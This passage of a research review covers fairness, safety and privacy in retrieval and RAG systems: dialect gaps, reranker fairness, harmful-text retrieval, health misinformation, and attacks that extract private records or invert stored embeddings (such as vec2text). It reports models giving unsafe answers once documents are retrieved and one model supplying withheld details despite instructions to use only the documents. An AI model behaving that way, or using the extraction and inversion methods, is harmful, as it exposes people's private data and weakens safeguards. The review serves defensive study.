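| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | +0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | +0.023 |

A reply that drops from first place to second loses 0.5 in reciprocal rank, so a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to one reply in ten dropping from first to second. The vocabulary control barely changed the gaps for the rewritten questions, but it also barely changed them for BM25, so it is no more informative here than in the political test.

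The rewritten questions probably exaggerate the effect. Earlier researchers had checked the rewriting methods with AAL speakers on other kinds of text, but nobody repeated the check on these medical questions. Tang and colleagues found real AAL features in the output, such as "y'all" and the double modal "might can", alongside errors that don't belong to any dialect. The software sometimes replaced "I" with "she", turned "my gum" into "for me gum" or garbled a word. Such errors can change who the patient is, and they may also explain part of the probes' F1 score of about 99% for dialect, because a classifier can learn to recognise them.

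The real questions avoid these errors but come from different patients with different problems. The words most typical of the AAL group included "she", "periods" and "baby", which reflect subject matter rather than dialect. Some of the gap could arise because those questions were harder to match to their replies.

Translation is the most useful of the three comparisons because it keeps the patient and the problem the same. It helped BGE-large, Llama-Nemotron and BM25, which is good evidence that dialect itself makes these retrievers less accurate. But it closed only about half of Llama-Nemotron's gap and somewhat more than half of BM25's, and it made no measurable difference to the other three retrievers.

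Tang and colleagues conclude that translating queries is not enough and that the retrievers' internal representations probably need to change. However, real AAL wording may reduce the performance of the three retrievers that did not improve very little, and their gaps may come mostly from the different questions. The researchers estimate that dialect changes these models' MRR by no more than about 0.015. This estimate depends on accurate translation, and a translation that lost medical details could have hidden a benefit.

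In a RAG system, dialect can also affect the language model that reads the results. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, rewrote 400 questions about emails using grammatical features of Indian, Singaporean, Black South African and Nigerian English. The share of correct answers fell by 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points, from 92.8%. On average, the right email dropped out of the top five for only an additional 0.9% of the questions, so most of the drop in accuracy came after retrieval. The rewrites were a deliberate worst case that applied every documented feature as heavily as possible.

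### Do rerankers treat groups fairly?

Tests of language models as rerankers mostly measure which documents get prominent positions. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) compared three rerankers that write out their reasoning before judging a document (Rank1, Qwen3-Reranker and ReasonRank) with three that do not (MonoT5, RankZephyr and RankLLaMA). They tested them on English Wikipedia articles from a 2022 fair-ranking competition, which were labelled with attributes such as gender, occupation and geography.

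Their measure is attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF):

AWRF = 1 − JS(exposure in the ranking, target exposure)

Exposure is each group's share of the results, with more weight for higher positions. A group's target is the average of its share of the relevant articles and its share of the world population. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

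If 70% of the relevant biographies are about men and men are half the world's population, the target is 60% men and 40% women. A ranking that gives men 80% of the exposure then has a divergence of about 0.035 and an AWRF of 0.965. A sizeable imbalance between two groups can therefore lower AWRF only slightly.

Reasoning made almost no difference to fairness. The rerankers' overall AWRF for the top ten was between 0.333 and 0.344 in the ordinary searches, while nDCG, the measure of relevance, ranged from 0.271 to 0.765. In a separate test, the researchers used the relevance labels to build a nearly ideal list of candidates. AWRF was still only 0.345 to 0.353, although two rerankers reached a perfect nDCG of 1.

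Samuel and colleagues found that the reranked lists were statistically equivalent in fairness to the original lists. But their test counted any difference below 0.05 as equivalent, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores was smaller than that. The overall score also combines all eight attributes. It is probably low for every ranking because ten results cannot represent all the combinations of attributes in the target, which would make real differences between rerankers hard to detect.

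The scores for single attributes are easier to interpret. MonoT5 (without reasoning) and ReasonRank (with reasoning) both had perfect relevance on the nearly ideal candidates, so relevance does not affect the comparison.

| Attribute | MonoT5 | ReasonRank |
|---|---|---|
| Number of languages with a version of the article | 0.959 | 0.941 |
| Gender | 0.901 | 0.926 |
| Geography of the article's sources | 0.890 | 0.864 |
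| Geography of the article's subject | 0.827 | 0.820 |

Subject geography was the least fair attribute for all six rerankers. Samuel and colleagues suggest that articles often do not state a location, so a model that reads only the text cannot balance results by location. Geography also has more categories than gender, which makes it harder to balance within ten results. A reranker also cannot add articles from places that are missing from its 500 candidates.

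An earlier study on the same data, *Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), looked at gender and geography in the rankings of general-purpose language models. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, reports that Mistral-7B, unlike the other models, strongly favoured items about men when it compared relevant items.

### When the model knows something about the user

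Language models also rank items for individual users, in both search and recommendation. In *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked early versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2 to rank news stories or job adverts from a person's browsing or application history. They stated the person's gender, race or continent in some prompts and gave only a first name typical of a group in others.

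The study measured unfairness as the average distance between each group's ranking accuracy and the mean for all groups. If accuracy is 0.50 with men's names and 0.46 with women's, the mean is 0.48 and the unfairness is 0.02. For gender and race, names caused about two to four times as much unfairness as stated attributes. For continent, names and stated attributes caused similar amounts. When prompts differed only in the name, ChatGPT ranked political news higher for men's names, and health and arts news higher for women's. Removing gender and race from a user's profile is therefore not enough to keep them from affecting these models' rankings.

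Xu and colleagues also found that Llama 2's word vectors place names close to words for the matching gender and race. This suggests that the association comes from pretraining text, but the researchers did not examine or change that text.

A user's history can reveal political views in the same way. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, had three language models rerank YouTube's recommendations to suit what a person had recently watched. The main analysis covered viewers with right-leaning histories. In YouTube's own order, a video that shared the viewer's lean had a 50% chance of ranking above one that did not, the same as in a random order. The language models raised this to between 59% and 71%. Ranking the videos by vector similarity alone, with text-embedding-3-large, gave 69%.

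Videos that match a viewer's politics often match the viewer's favourite topics too, so the researchers used artificial viewing histories to separate the two. Each system had to choose between videos on the viewer's topic from the opposite side and videos on other topics from the viewer's side. For abortion and immigration, all the systems favoured the viewer's topic. For elections, the language models tended to favour the viewer's side, while the embedding model still favoured the topic. When all the candidates were on one topic, every system favoured the viewer's side.

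With a prompt for more varied viewpoints and less conspiratorial or extreme content, the chance that a like-minded video ranked higher was 13 to 24 percentage points lower than with the plain prompt. The new rankings matched the viewer's interests less closely than the plain prompt's rankings, but at least as well as YouTube's own order.

A language model can also favour certain news outlets regardless of what their articles say. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between three AllSides articles about the same event, one each from the left, centre and right. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models often chose the right-leaning article under its new name.

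## Harmful passages in results and in the answers built on them

The loss used to train a retriever does not account for what a reader might do with a passage. If someone asks how to commit a crime, the most relevant passage is the one with the instructions, so a retriever that gets better at matching queries to passages will usually get better at finding it. A model could learn to hold such passages back only if its training examples penalised them, and ordinary relevance labels do not. Harmful passages can also hurt the person searching, as when a patient's question matches a page with false medical advice.

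### Finding harmful text on request

In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) measured how well retrievers find harmful text. They started from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests used to test whether language models refuse. They had a language model with weak safeguards write a matching document for each request, and used a safety classifier to confirm that the documents were harmful. They then split the documents into 1,796 short passages and mixed these with Wikipedia passages. The requests and their passages make up the AdvBench-IR test set, which covers cybercrime, weapons and drugs, misinformation, harassment and other illegal activities.

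A retriever succeeds on a request if its top result (top-1) or one of its first five (top-5) is a passage written for that request. For comparison, the researchers also searched the same collection with ordinary questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA.

| Retriever | Harmful, top-1 | Harmful, top-5 | NQ, top-1 | NQ, top-5 | TriviaQA, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96% | 34.42% | 44.52% | 66.54% | 53.12% |
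| Contriever | 50.19% | 71.92% | 40.58% | 66.51% | 53.09% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35% | 81.92% | 50.91% | 75.87% | 66.62% |
| NV-Embed | 59.04% | 78.46% | 59.61% | 78.84% | 72.29% |
| Promptriever | 49.23% | 78.08% | 50.22% | 73.85% | 66.83% |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69% | 78.46% | 62.66% | 80.66% | 74.65% |

DPR and Contriever are built on small BERT-type models, while the other four retrievers are built on large language models. These four put a matching harmful passage in the top five results for at least 78% of requests, and they also did best on ordinary questions.

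Across the six retrievers, the correlation between top-1 scores on NQ and on harmful requests is about 0.5, weaker than the strong correlation BehnamGhader and colleagues describe. DPR's very low score on harmful requests accounts for part of even that correlation. BGE-en-icl had the best scores on ordinary questions but only the third-best top-1 score on harmful requests. DPR may have done so badly on harmful requests because it learned from questions, including those in NQ and TriviaQA, whereas most AdvBench requests are commands.

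The high scores probably overstate how easy the task would be on real pages. A document written to answer a request tends to repeat the request's wording, and Wikipedia has few passages that closely compete with it. BehnamGhader and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that retrievers trained on relevance labels tend to favour machine-written text. Five of the six retrievers ranked a harmful passage first for more than 90% of requests, though often one written for a different request.

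The researchers planted the passages, so the study measures what retrievers can find, not what a search of a public corpus would return. It also doesn't show that retrievers learn to prefer harmful text, because a retriever with no such preference would still score well on this test.

### Safety training of the backbone

Two of the retrievers, LLM2Vec and Promptriever, are built on a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The refusal training made no visible difference. Their average top-1 score on harmful requests was 55.3%, compared with 55.9% for NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl, which are built on models without such training. BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers poorly to retrieval.

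This is to be expected, because safety training teaches a language model to write refusals, while a retriever only outputs vectors. Retrieval training rewards placing a request's vector near the vector of its answer. The model may still represent the request as harmful without giving any passage a lower score.

The four retrievers also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison is not controlled. A stricter test would apply the same retrieval training to two versions of one backbone, one from before safety training and one from after.

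### Misleading health pages

Relevance is also a poor guide to accuracy. A page that recommends ice for a burn matches the query "put ice on a burn" at least as well as one that warns against it. TREC, the US evaluation programme, ran a series of competitions on this problem, and *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker describes the third.

The competitors searched more than a billion English web pages from the uncleaned version of C4. The organisers avoided the cleaned version because its filters had removed section headings and other important text. Each topic was a question about whether a treatment helps with a health problem, and the organisers used a credible source to determine the correct answer.

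Assessors judged whether each page was useful, whether it supported the treatment and how credible it was. They did so without looking at the organisers' answer. A page counts as correct if it supports a treatment that works or advises against one that does not. The organisers combined these judgements into a scale from 12 to −3:

- A very useful, correct page of excellent credibility gets 12.
- A page that is not useful gets 0.
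- A useful but incorrect page gets −1, −2 or −3, and the most credible pages get −3.

On this scale, a useless page ranks above a wrong one, and a wrong page ranks lower if it comes from a source people would trust.

Each system received two "compatibility" scores, which measure how closely its ranking resembles an ideal one, with more weight on the top positions. The first compares the ranking with the best possible ordering of the helpful pages, and the second with an ordering of the harmful pages, starting with the worst. A good system scores high on the first and low on the second. The assessors had time for only 35 of the 50 topics, and the organisers dropped three of those because no harmful pages turned up, so the results cover 32.

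| System | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, short query | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| BM25, full question | 0.130 | 0.123 |
| Neural reranker (mt5), full question | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| Two-stage neural reranker (mdt5), full question | 0.203 | 0.168 |
| BM25 over curated health pages, short query | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| Separate models for usefulness, support and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| Vera, given the right answer | about 0.298 | about 0.040 |

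The mt5 reranker reordered BM25's results by relevance. Compared with BM25 on the full question, it raised the helpful score by half and the harmful score by a quarter. The two-stage version raised both scores further. The rerankers were better than BM25 at finding pages about the treatment, whether or not those pages were correct.

Both scores improved when BM25 searched a curated set of pages instead of the whole collection. The ranking formula stayed the same, so this is good evidence that part of the problem lies in the index.

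A low harmful score alone does not show that a system is safe, because the system may have found few pages of any kind, helpful or harmful. One entry scored only 0.022 for harmful pages and 0.006 for helpful ones. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022), a competitor's report, therefore emphasises the difference between the two scores.

The best results came from Vera, which combines a relevance ranker with a model that predicts whether a page supports the right answer. In 2021, its developers rewrote each question by hand to agree with the organisers' answer. The result shows that a reranker can push wrong pages down when it is given the right answer, which an ordinary search engine usually has to work out first.

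In *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, Pradeep and Lin tried to remove this dependence by having a language model predict the answer. TREC's *Health Misinformation Track results* for 2022 include an automatic Vera run that used only the question. It scored 0.321 for helpful pages and 0.116 for harmful ones. The harmful score was almost three times the one Vera got in 2021 with the answer supplied, but the topics had changed, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

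Adding a credibility score to a relevance score may not be enough either. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) describes a system that merged scores for relevance, credibility and misinformation. All its runs beat the median on every measure except harmfulness, and the usual ways of merging the scores tended to favour finding helpful pages over avoiding harmful ones. Fernández-Pichel and Losada (2025) instead use a language model to generate alternative queries designed to retrieve more helpful and fewer harmful pages.

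### Toxic text in an early retrieval-augmented model

In a retrieval-augmented system, harmful text can affect people who never open the page, because a language model may use it in the answers they read. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the earlier measurements of this effect. The team rebuilt RETRO, a language model that looks up similar text while it writes. Its index was the whole pretraining corpus of 330 billion tokens, cut into 5.3 billion chunks. An unmodified BERT model supplied the vectors for the search, so the retriever had no training on relevance labels.

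The researchers had the model continue sentences from a standard toxicity test and scored toxicity from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.177 for the retrieved text and 0.146 for the model's continuations. These averages alone cannot show that one caused the other, since a toxic prompt could lead to both toxic search results and a toxic continuation.

Changing the index gave stronger evidence. With the pretraining corpus as the index, the estimated probability of toxic output was 39% to 40%. With Wikipedia as the index, it was 35%, and the mean toxicity of the retrieved text fell to 0.132. A comparable GPT model without retrieval scored 37%. With the same model weights, retrieval therefore made the output slightly more or slightly less toxic depending on the index's contents.

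Retrieving more candidates and keeping only the two least toxic made little further difference. The researchers suggest that the additional candidates were less similar to the prompt, so the model attended less to them. RETRO only continued text and was not trained to refuse requests, so these results do not show how retrieval affects refusals in a modern assistant.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

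In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven language models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs that BM25 had retrieved from Wikipedia. A classifier judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

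According to checks by two language models, only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question. This is one of the few estimates of how often a real, unmanipulated collection answers such questions, though it applies only to BM25 and Wikipedia.

When the set contained a harmful answer, Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe response 31.5% of the time. When it did not, the rate was still 7.9%. Weighting the two rates by how often each kind of set occurred gives the overall figure:

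0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% = 9.2%

If the operator replaced every harmful set with one as harmless as the rest, the rate of unsafe answers would fall from 9.2% to about 7.9%. Removing harmful pages from the corpus would therefore solve only a small part of this problem. The estimate assumes that questions with harmful sets are otherwise like the other questions, which is doubtful because most of the harmful sets were about malware.

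An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers based on safe documents. In some, the model had used harmless information for a harmful purpose. In others, it had added details learned in training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. They suspect that the model is less likely to refuse because a request to summarise sources differs from the requests in safety training.

The effect varied greatly between models. With safe documents, the unsafe rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o but only from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemma-7B's apparent safety came partly from being bad at using documents, since it refused 22.2% of harmless questions in a separate test.

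Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found a similar loss when they let models run their own searches. They tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini on two sets of harmful requests, and a judge model scored safety from 1 to 5. Every model scored lower on average with retrieval on both sets, although some differences were within the margin of error. On one set, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4.59 to 4.10 with Wikipedia access and to between 4.00 and 4.06 with web access. A reminder to consider safety raised these scores to 4.46. On harmless prompts, retrieval made no significant difference to the one model tested.

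Most of the loss in safety appeared with a single retrieved document. A better search method, which raised recall on a separate test from 16.8% to 49.7%, did not reduce safety further. The researchers concluded that the loss was largely independent of what the model retrieved. But their agents, unlike the models without retrieval, also received instructions to search and then answer. The experiment had no condition with irrelevant documents, so it could not separate the effect of the retrieved text from the effect of the instructions.

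### Why the topic of the page matters

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated these effects by choosing the documents themselves. They tested five open models under four conditions, using 346 harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The table shows how often each model answered the harmful questions correctly.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
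|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three safety classifiers separately judged whether the responses were harmful. The harmful rates were lower than the accuracy rates, but all five models gave the most harmful responses when the answer was in the documents and the fewest when the documents were unrelated. Harm therefore depends heavily on what the model retrieves, and extra text alone does not make a model unsafe. The low rates with unrelated documents are only partly reassuring, because the models often declined by saying that the documents lacked the information, not that the request was dangerous.

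When the documents were on the same topic but did not contain the answer, the rate of harmful responses stayed near or below its level without documents for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, rose slightly for Phi and rose clearly for Qwen. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents did not contain the information and then supplied it from its training.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, ran a similar test with real web pages. They collected 1,405 pages related to 320 harmful requests and rated each page from 1 (opposes the harmful act) to 5 (enables it). They then gave eight open models the address of a page to fetch and scored the responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

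The average score was 1.80 without retrieval and 2.66 with a page on the topic. With an unrelated page it was 1.72, so retrieval alone did not raise the score. Pages that enabled the act raised the average most, to 2.91, but even pages that opposed it, such as safety warnings, raised it to 2.25. The harmful details in these responses were often absent from the page. Nawal and colleagues think that a page about a dangerous subject prompts the model to use information from its training.

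The choice of models explains much of the apparent conflict between the finding about warning pages and the mixed results in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and in both, on-topic pages without the answer clearly made Qwen less safe and had little or no effect on the other two. Four of Nawal and colleagues' eight models were Qwen models. Warning pages raised the average for these four by about 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four.

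The average also varied with how the page reached the model, from 2.47 when the text was already in the prompt to 2.44 when the model fetched the page in an earlier, harmless step. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it.

Effects on closed models were mostly smaller. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, but raised the scores of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. The study supplied the pages' addresses, so it does not measure how often an agent would find such pages by itself. In a separate check, though, 10 of 11 models chose to run a search in response to at least 5% of the harmful requests. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

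When the retrieved text does contain harmful instructions, the risk is much higher. BehnamGhader and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B ten passages that NV-Embed had retrieved from their planted collection, and a classifier judged 67% of its answers harmful. Filtering documents would help most in such cases. But *SafeSearch* (2025), which presents a method for training safer search agents, reports that agents can produce harmful answers even when every document is safe. The method also rewards the agent for writing safe search queries, and harmful answers increased when the researchers removed that reward.

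### Harmful text in the training corpus

None of these experiments deliberately varied the amount of harmful text in a retriever's training corpus. A literature search in late 2026 found no study that tested whether training on such text makes a retriever favour harmful passages.

The closest evidence comes from studies of harmless features. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) added a meaningless prefix to 50%, 90% or all of the relevant documents in a training set, then tested the retrievers on relevant documents, half of which had the prefix. The more common the prefix was among relevant training documents, the more strongly it was associated with a retriever's general preference for a document. Yu and colleagues found the same kind of effect for the position of the answer.

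If harmful text works the same way, its presence in the training corpus matters less than how it is labelled. Training should produce a preference for abuse only if abuse is more common among the positives than among the negatives. In a set of forum posts and replies, for example, where the negatives are replies to other posts, abuse would be about equally common in both groups.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a retriever on data that differs only in whether some of the positives are harmful, then compare their scores for harmful and harmless passages of equal relevance.

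However, a ranker can return harmful results without being trained on harmful text. *Vera* (2021), which introduced a health search system, reports that rankers trained on MS MARCO can promote harmful misinformation even though that dataset is mostly credible text. A ranker that has learned only to match a question with text on the same subject will return a false answer if the index contains one.

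## Private information in the index, the vectors and the weights

Personal information can be in three parts of a retrieval system: the text in the index, the vectors that a dense retriever computes from that text, and the weights of the trained models. Anyone who can query the system can reach the text in the index, but reading the vectors usually requires a security breach or a job at the company that hosts them. Testing what personal information the weights expose requires access to the model's outputs, and there is little evidence that a retriever's weights expose much.

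### Personal details in retrieved text

A retriever returns whole passages, which often contain more than the searcher asked for. When someone asks a medical chatbot about back pain, the retriever may return another patient's message that includes their age, medical history and phone number. In a RAG system, the language model receives that message in its prompt and may repeat it.

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge", reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and sorted leaks by where they start:

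- Stored documents leak when someone leaves them unprotected or indexes them without removing personal details.
- The vector database leaks when an intruder copies the vectors or the text stored with them.
- Retrieved passages leak when the search picks a sensitive document for a user who should not see it.
- Answers leak when the language model repeats private text, or when the system keeps old answers in a log.
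- Prompts leak when a system stores one user's question and later reveals it to another.

The starting point determines which defence can work. Deleting a phone number from the stored documents protects every later stage, but then nobody can look it up. A check on the retrieved passages keeps the number available to people with permission.

The obvious safeguard is to check what each user may read and search only those documents, so that a nurse's query covers only patients on the same ward. The check should come before the ranking. If the retriever picks ten passages and the system then discards nine, the nurse gets one result even if the index holds plenty of permitted ones. Bodea and colleagues scored defences from 0 to 1, and gave access control for vector databases 0.65 for relevance but only 0.17 for maturity. Access control doesn't help a public search engine, because all its users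 have the same permissions.

### Search by name

Public facts can be hard to find, which gives people a protection that privacy lawyers call "practical obscurity". Indexing can remove it. For example, a parish newsletter might give a woman's street, a staff page her employer, and an old forum post under her full name her diagnosis. A stranger would have to know about all three pages to connect them. Once they are in one index, a search for her name can return them together, and a language model can combine them into a paragraph.

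Redacting pages one at a time does not stop someone from combining details, such as a street name and an employer, that may be harmless alone. Dense retrieval could make this worse because it can also find pages that describe a person without using the query's exact words. A literature search in late 2026 found no experiment that measured the added exposure. An experiment could compare what strangers can learn about consenting volunteers with and without an index searchable by name.

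### Extraction attacks and defences

Most measurements of leakage come from deliberate attacks, so they show what a determined user can extract rather than how often details leak by accident. In *RAG-CT*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one RAG system on patients' conversations with doctors and another on public emails from Enron, a bankrupt US energy company. They tried four published attacks, which use crafted questions to make the language model repeat the retrieved text. The attacker could only send questions and read answers.

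The table shows the share of 100 attack prompts that exposed at least one personal detail from the medical conversations. Each range runs from the least to the most successful attack on a small Llama 2 model.

| Defence | Successful attack prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 69–93% |
| Rephrasing the query | 43–100% |
| Summarising the retrieved passages | 45–72% |
| Filtering by fixed rules | 3–45% |
| Checking shortened versions of the prompt with a safety filter | 3–47% |
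| RAG-CT | 0–8% |

On the emails, every attack prompt succeeded when there was no defence.

RAG-CT checks the similarity scores of the retrieved records for signs of an attack. Lyu and colleagues observed that ordinary questions match several records about equally well, while attacks tend to match one record much better than the rest. For example, scores of 0.71, 0.69 and 0.68 would look normal, but 0.82, 0.55 and 0.52 would look suspicious. If the pattern is suspicious enough, the system refuses to answer.

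An honest user looking for one particular email also produces the suspicious pattern, so RAG-CT may refuse legitimate questions. Lyu and colleagues do not report how many ordinary questions it refused.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Decoding*, changed how the language model picks its words, without changing the search. They added random noise to the scores of the possible next words, with more noise where the model's predictions were less certain, to interrupt verbatim copying. They sent 250 attack prompts, each retrieving three documents, and counted how many of the 750 documents the model reproduced. Across three datasets and two models, the noise lowered this count by 6% to 51%. With Llama 2 on medical conversations, for example, it fell from 167 to 120. Adding the same amount of noise at every word lowered it almost as much, to 125.

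Very strong noise stopped the leaks completely but made the output unusable. At moderate noise levels, the answers had lower perplexity than before, meaning they were more predictable. Perplexity was the only measure of quality, and it does not show whether the answers were correct, since a fluent medical answer can still give the wrong dose.

In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) multiplied every document and query vector by the same secret random matrix, which shortened each vector to 100 numbers. This roughly preserves the distances between vectors, so the search still works, but close neighbours can change places in the ranking.

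On human rights cases from a European court, leakage fell from 21.3% to 2.1% with the language model Qwen3-4B. The F1 score of its answers, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, dropped from 97.3 to 95.4. With a smaller Llama 3 model, leakage fell from 37.9% to 2.2%, but F1 dropped from 97.2 to 66.7.

It is unclear why the projection would protect people so well. The language model still receives the retrieved text in its original wording. The nearest neighbour of one private record may also be another private record, in which case an attack that misses its target still exposes someone else's data.

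### From vectors back to text

A sentence's vector can reveal many of its words, so some operators are wrong to assume that vectors stored with an outside hosting company are unreadable. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) trained models to predict which words a sentence contained from its vector alone, and recovered 50% to 70% of the words, though not their order.

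Vectors can also identify a writer. Song and Raghunathan's method used only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author and matched texts to hundreds of authors 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods based on writing style. A vector could therefore help reveal who wrote an anonymous complaint.

Later methods recovered whole sentences. *ctELM* (2026) describes two from 2023. GEIA trains a language model to generate the original sentence from its vector, one token at a time. Vec2text adds a correction loop. One model drafts the text, the attacker computes the draft's vector, and a second model revises the draft to bring its vector closer to the stolen one. In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

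*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested vec2text on two commercial embedding models and on GTR-base, an older public one. The test used 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole text, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
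|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general requests | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia text | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts are requests to a chatbot, not patient records. Many follow a common pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, so the attacking model could guess part of the text. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well it guesses without the right vector. They also did not count recovered names or numbers separately, although a reconstruction with the right illness and the wrong name does much less harm than an exact one.

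These rates are far below 92%, but they do not show that newer embedding models are safer. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) also used vec2text to attack GTR vectors, with passages cut to 32 tokens. Their reconstructions of Wikipedia passages scored 0.96 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match in the right order. Elaasar and Lopes got only 0.42 for GTR-base on Wikipedia text. Both teams attacked the same type of embedding model, so most of the difference probably comes from how they trained and ran the attack and which texts they chose. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction, for instance, and a more thorough attack might also recover more from the commercial models.

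Vec2text requires the attacker to run the same embedding model on other texts, which is easy if the model is public or for sale. Training the attack takes about 60 hours on five GPUs for each commercial model. Two newer methods described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) need less preparation. ALGEN learns a linear conversion from the stolen vectors to those of the attacker's own model, and Zero2Text needs no training. According to the paper, every method it reviews needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their vectors. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes another method for attackers who cannot query the model directly, so keeping the model secret offers limited protection.

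Random projection may not offer much protection either, because it is a linear conversion and an attack that learns linear conversions, such as ALGEN, might reverse much of it. Yao and colleagues excluded this kind of attack from their tests.

Inversion matters most when vectors leak without their text. A RAG system also has to store the passages, often beside the vectors, and an intruder who copies both can read the passages directly. Bodea and colleagues found no work on protecting these stored passages.

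### Protecting the vectors

The simplest protection is to add random noise to each stored vector. Feng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry. A GTR vector has 768 entries and a length of 1, so the noise moves it by about:

0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28

The similarity score changes much less, because only the part of the noise along the query's vector, typically about 0.01, affects it. The ranking therefore stays mostly the same, but the inversion model's input changes noticeably because it includes all 768 entries of the vector.

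Feng and colleagues also tested replacing each document's vector with the vectors of ten "shadow queries", which a language model writes so that the document could answer them. An attacker who inverts one of these vectors gets a question about the document rather than its text. The table shows averages over ten test collections. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap between the recovered text and the original, and nDCG@10 measures search quality.

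| Stored vectors | ROUGE-1 of recovered text | Change in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.91 | none |
| With noise | 0.40 | −0.003 |
| Shadow queries | 0.27 | −0.016 |

Adding noise barely reduced retrieval quality in these tests, but each collection had only 100 queries and fewer than 10,000 documents. A large index has many more near ties, which a change of 0.01 could reverse. The attacking model was trained on clean vectors, and one trained on noisy vectors might recover more.

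The effect of shadow queries on search ranged from a gain of 0.038 on scientific claims to a loss of 0.075 on a collection of arguments. Shadow queries also require ten times as many vectors. When the attacker knew about the method and combined several shadow queries, ROUGE-1 rose to 0.34.

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether the sensitive words survived. A quarter of a short passage can include a full name and a diagnosis, and a shadow query about a named patient would contain the name. Redacting the text before computing its vectors protects the details that the redaction catches. Otherwise, stored vectors need the same access controls as the text they came from.

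### What the weights reveal

A retriever outputs vectors, so it cannot reproduce a training passage as a language model can. Researchers instead test what its weights retain with membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training data. *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning* (2021) explains that if a model was trained only on records of people with a sensitive condition, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that the person has the condition.

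The usual training loss raises the scores of matching query-document pairs, so a pair from the training data may score higher than a comparable pair that the model has never processed. An attacker can therefore guess that every pair scoring above some threshold was in the training data. This guess can wrongly include pairs that score highly because the document answers the query well.

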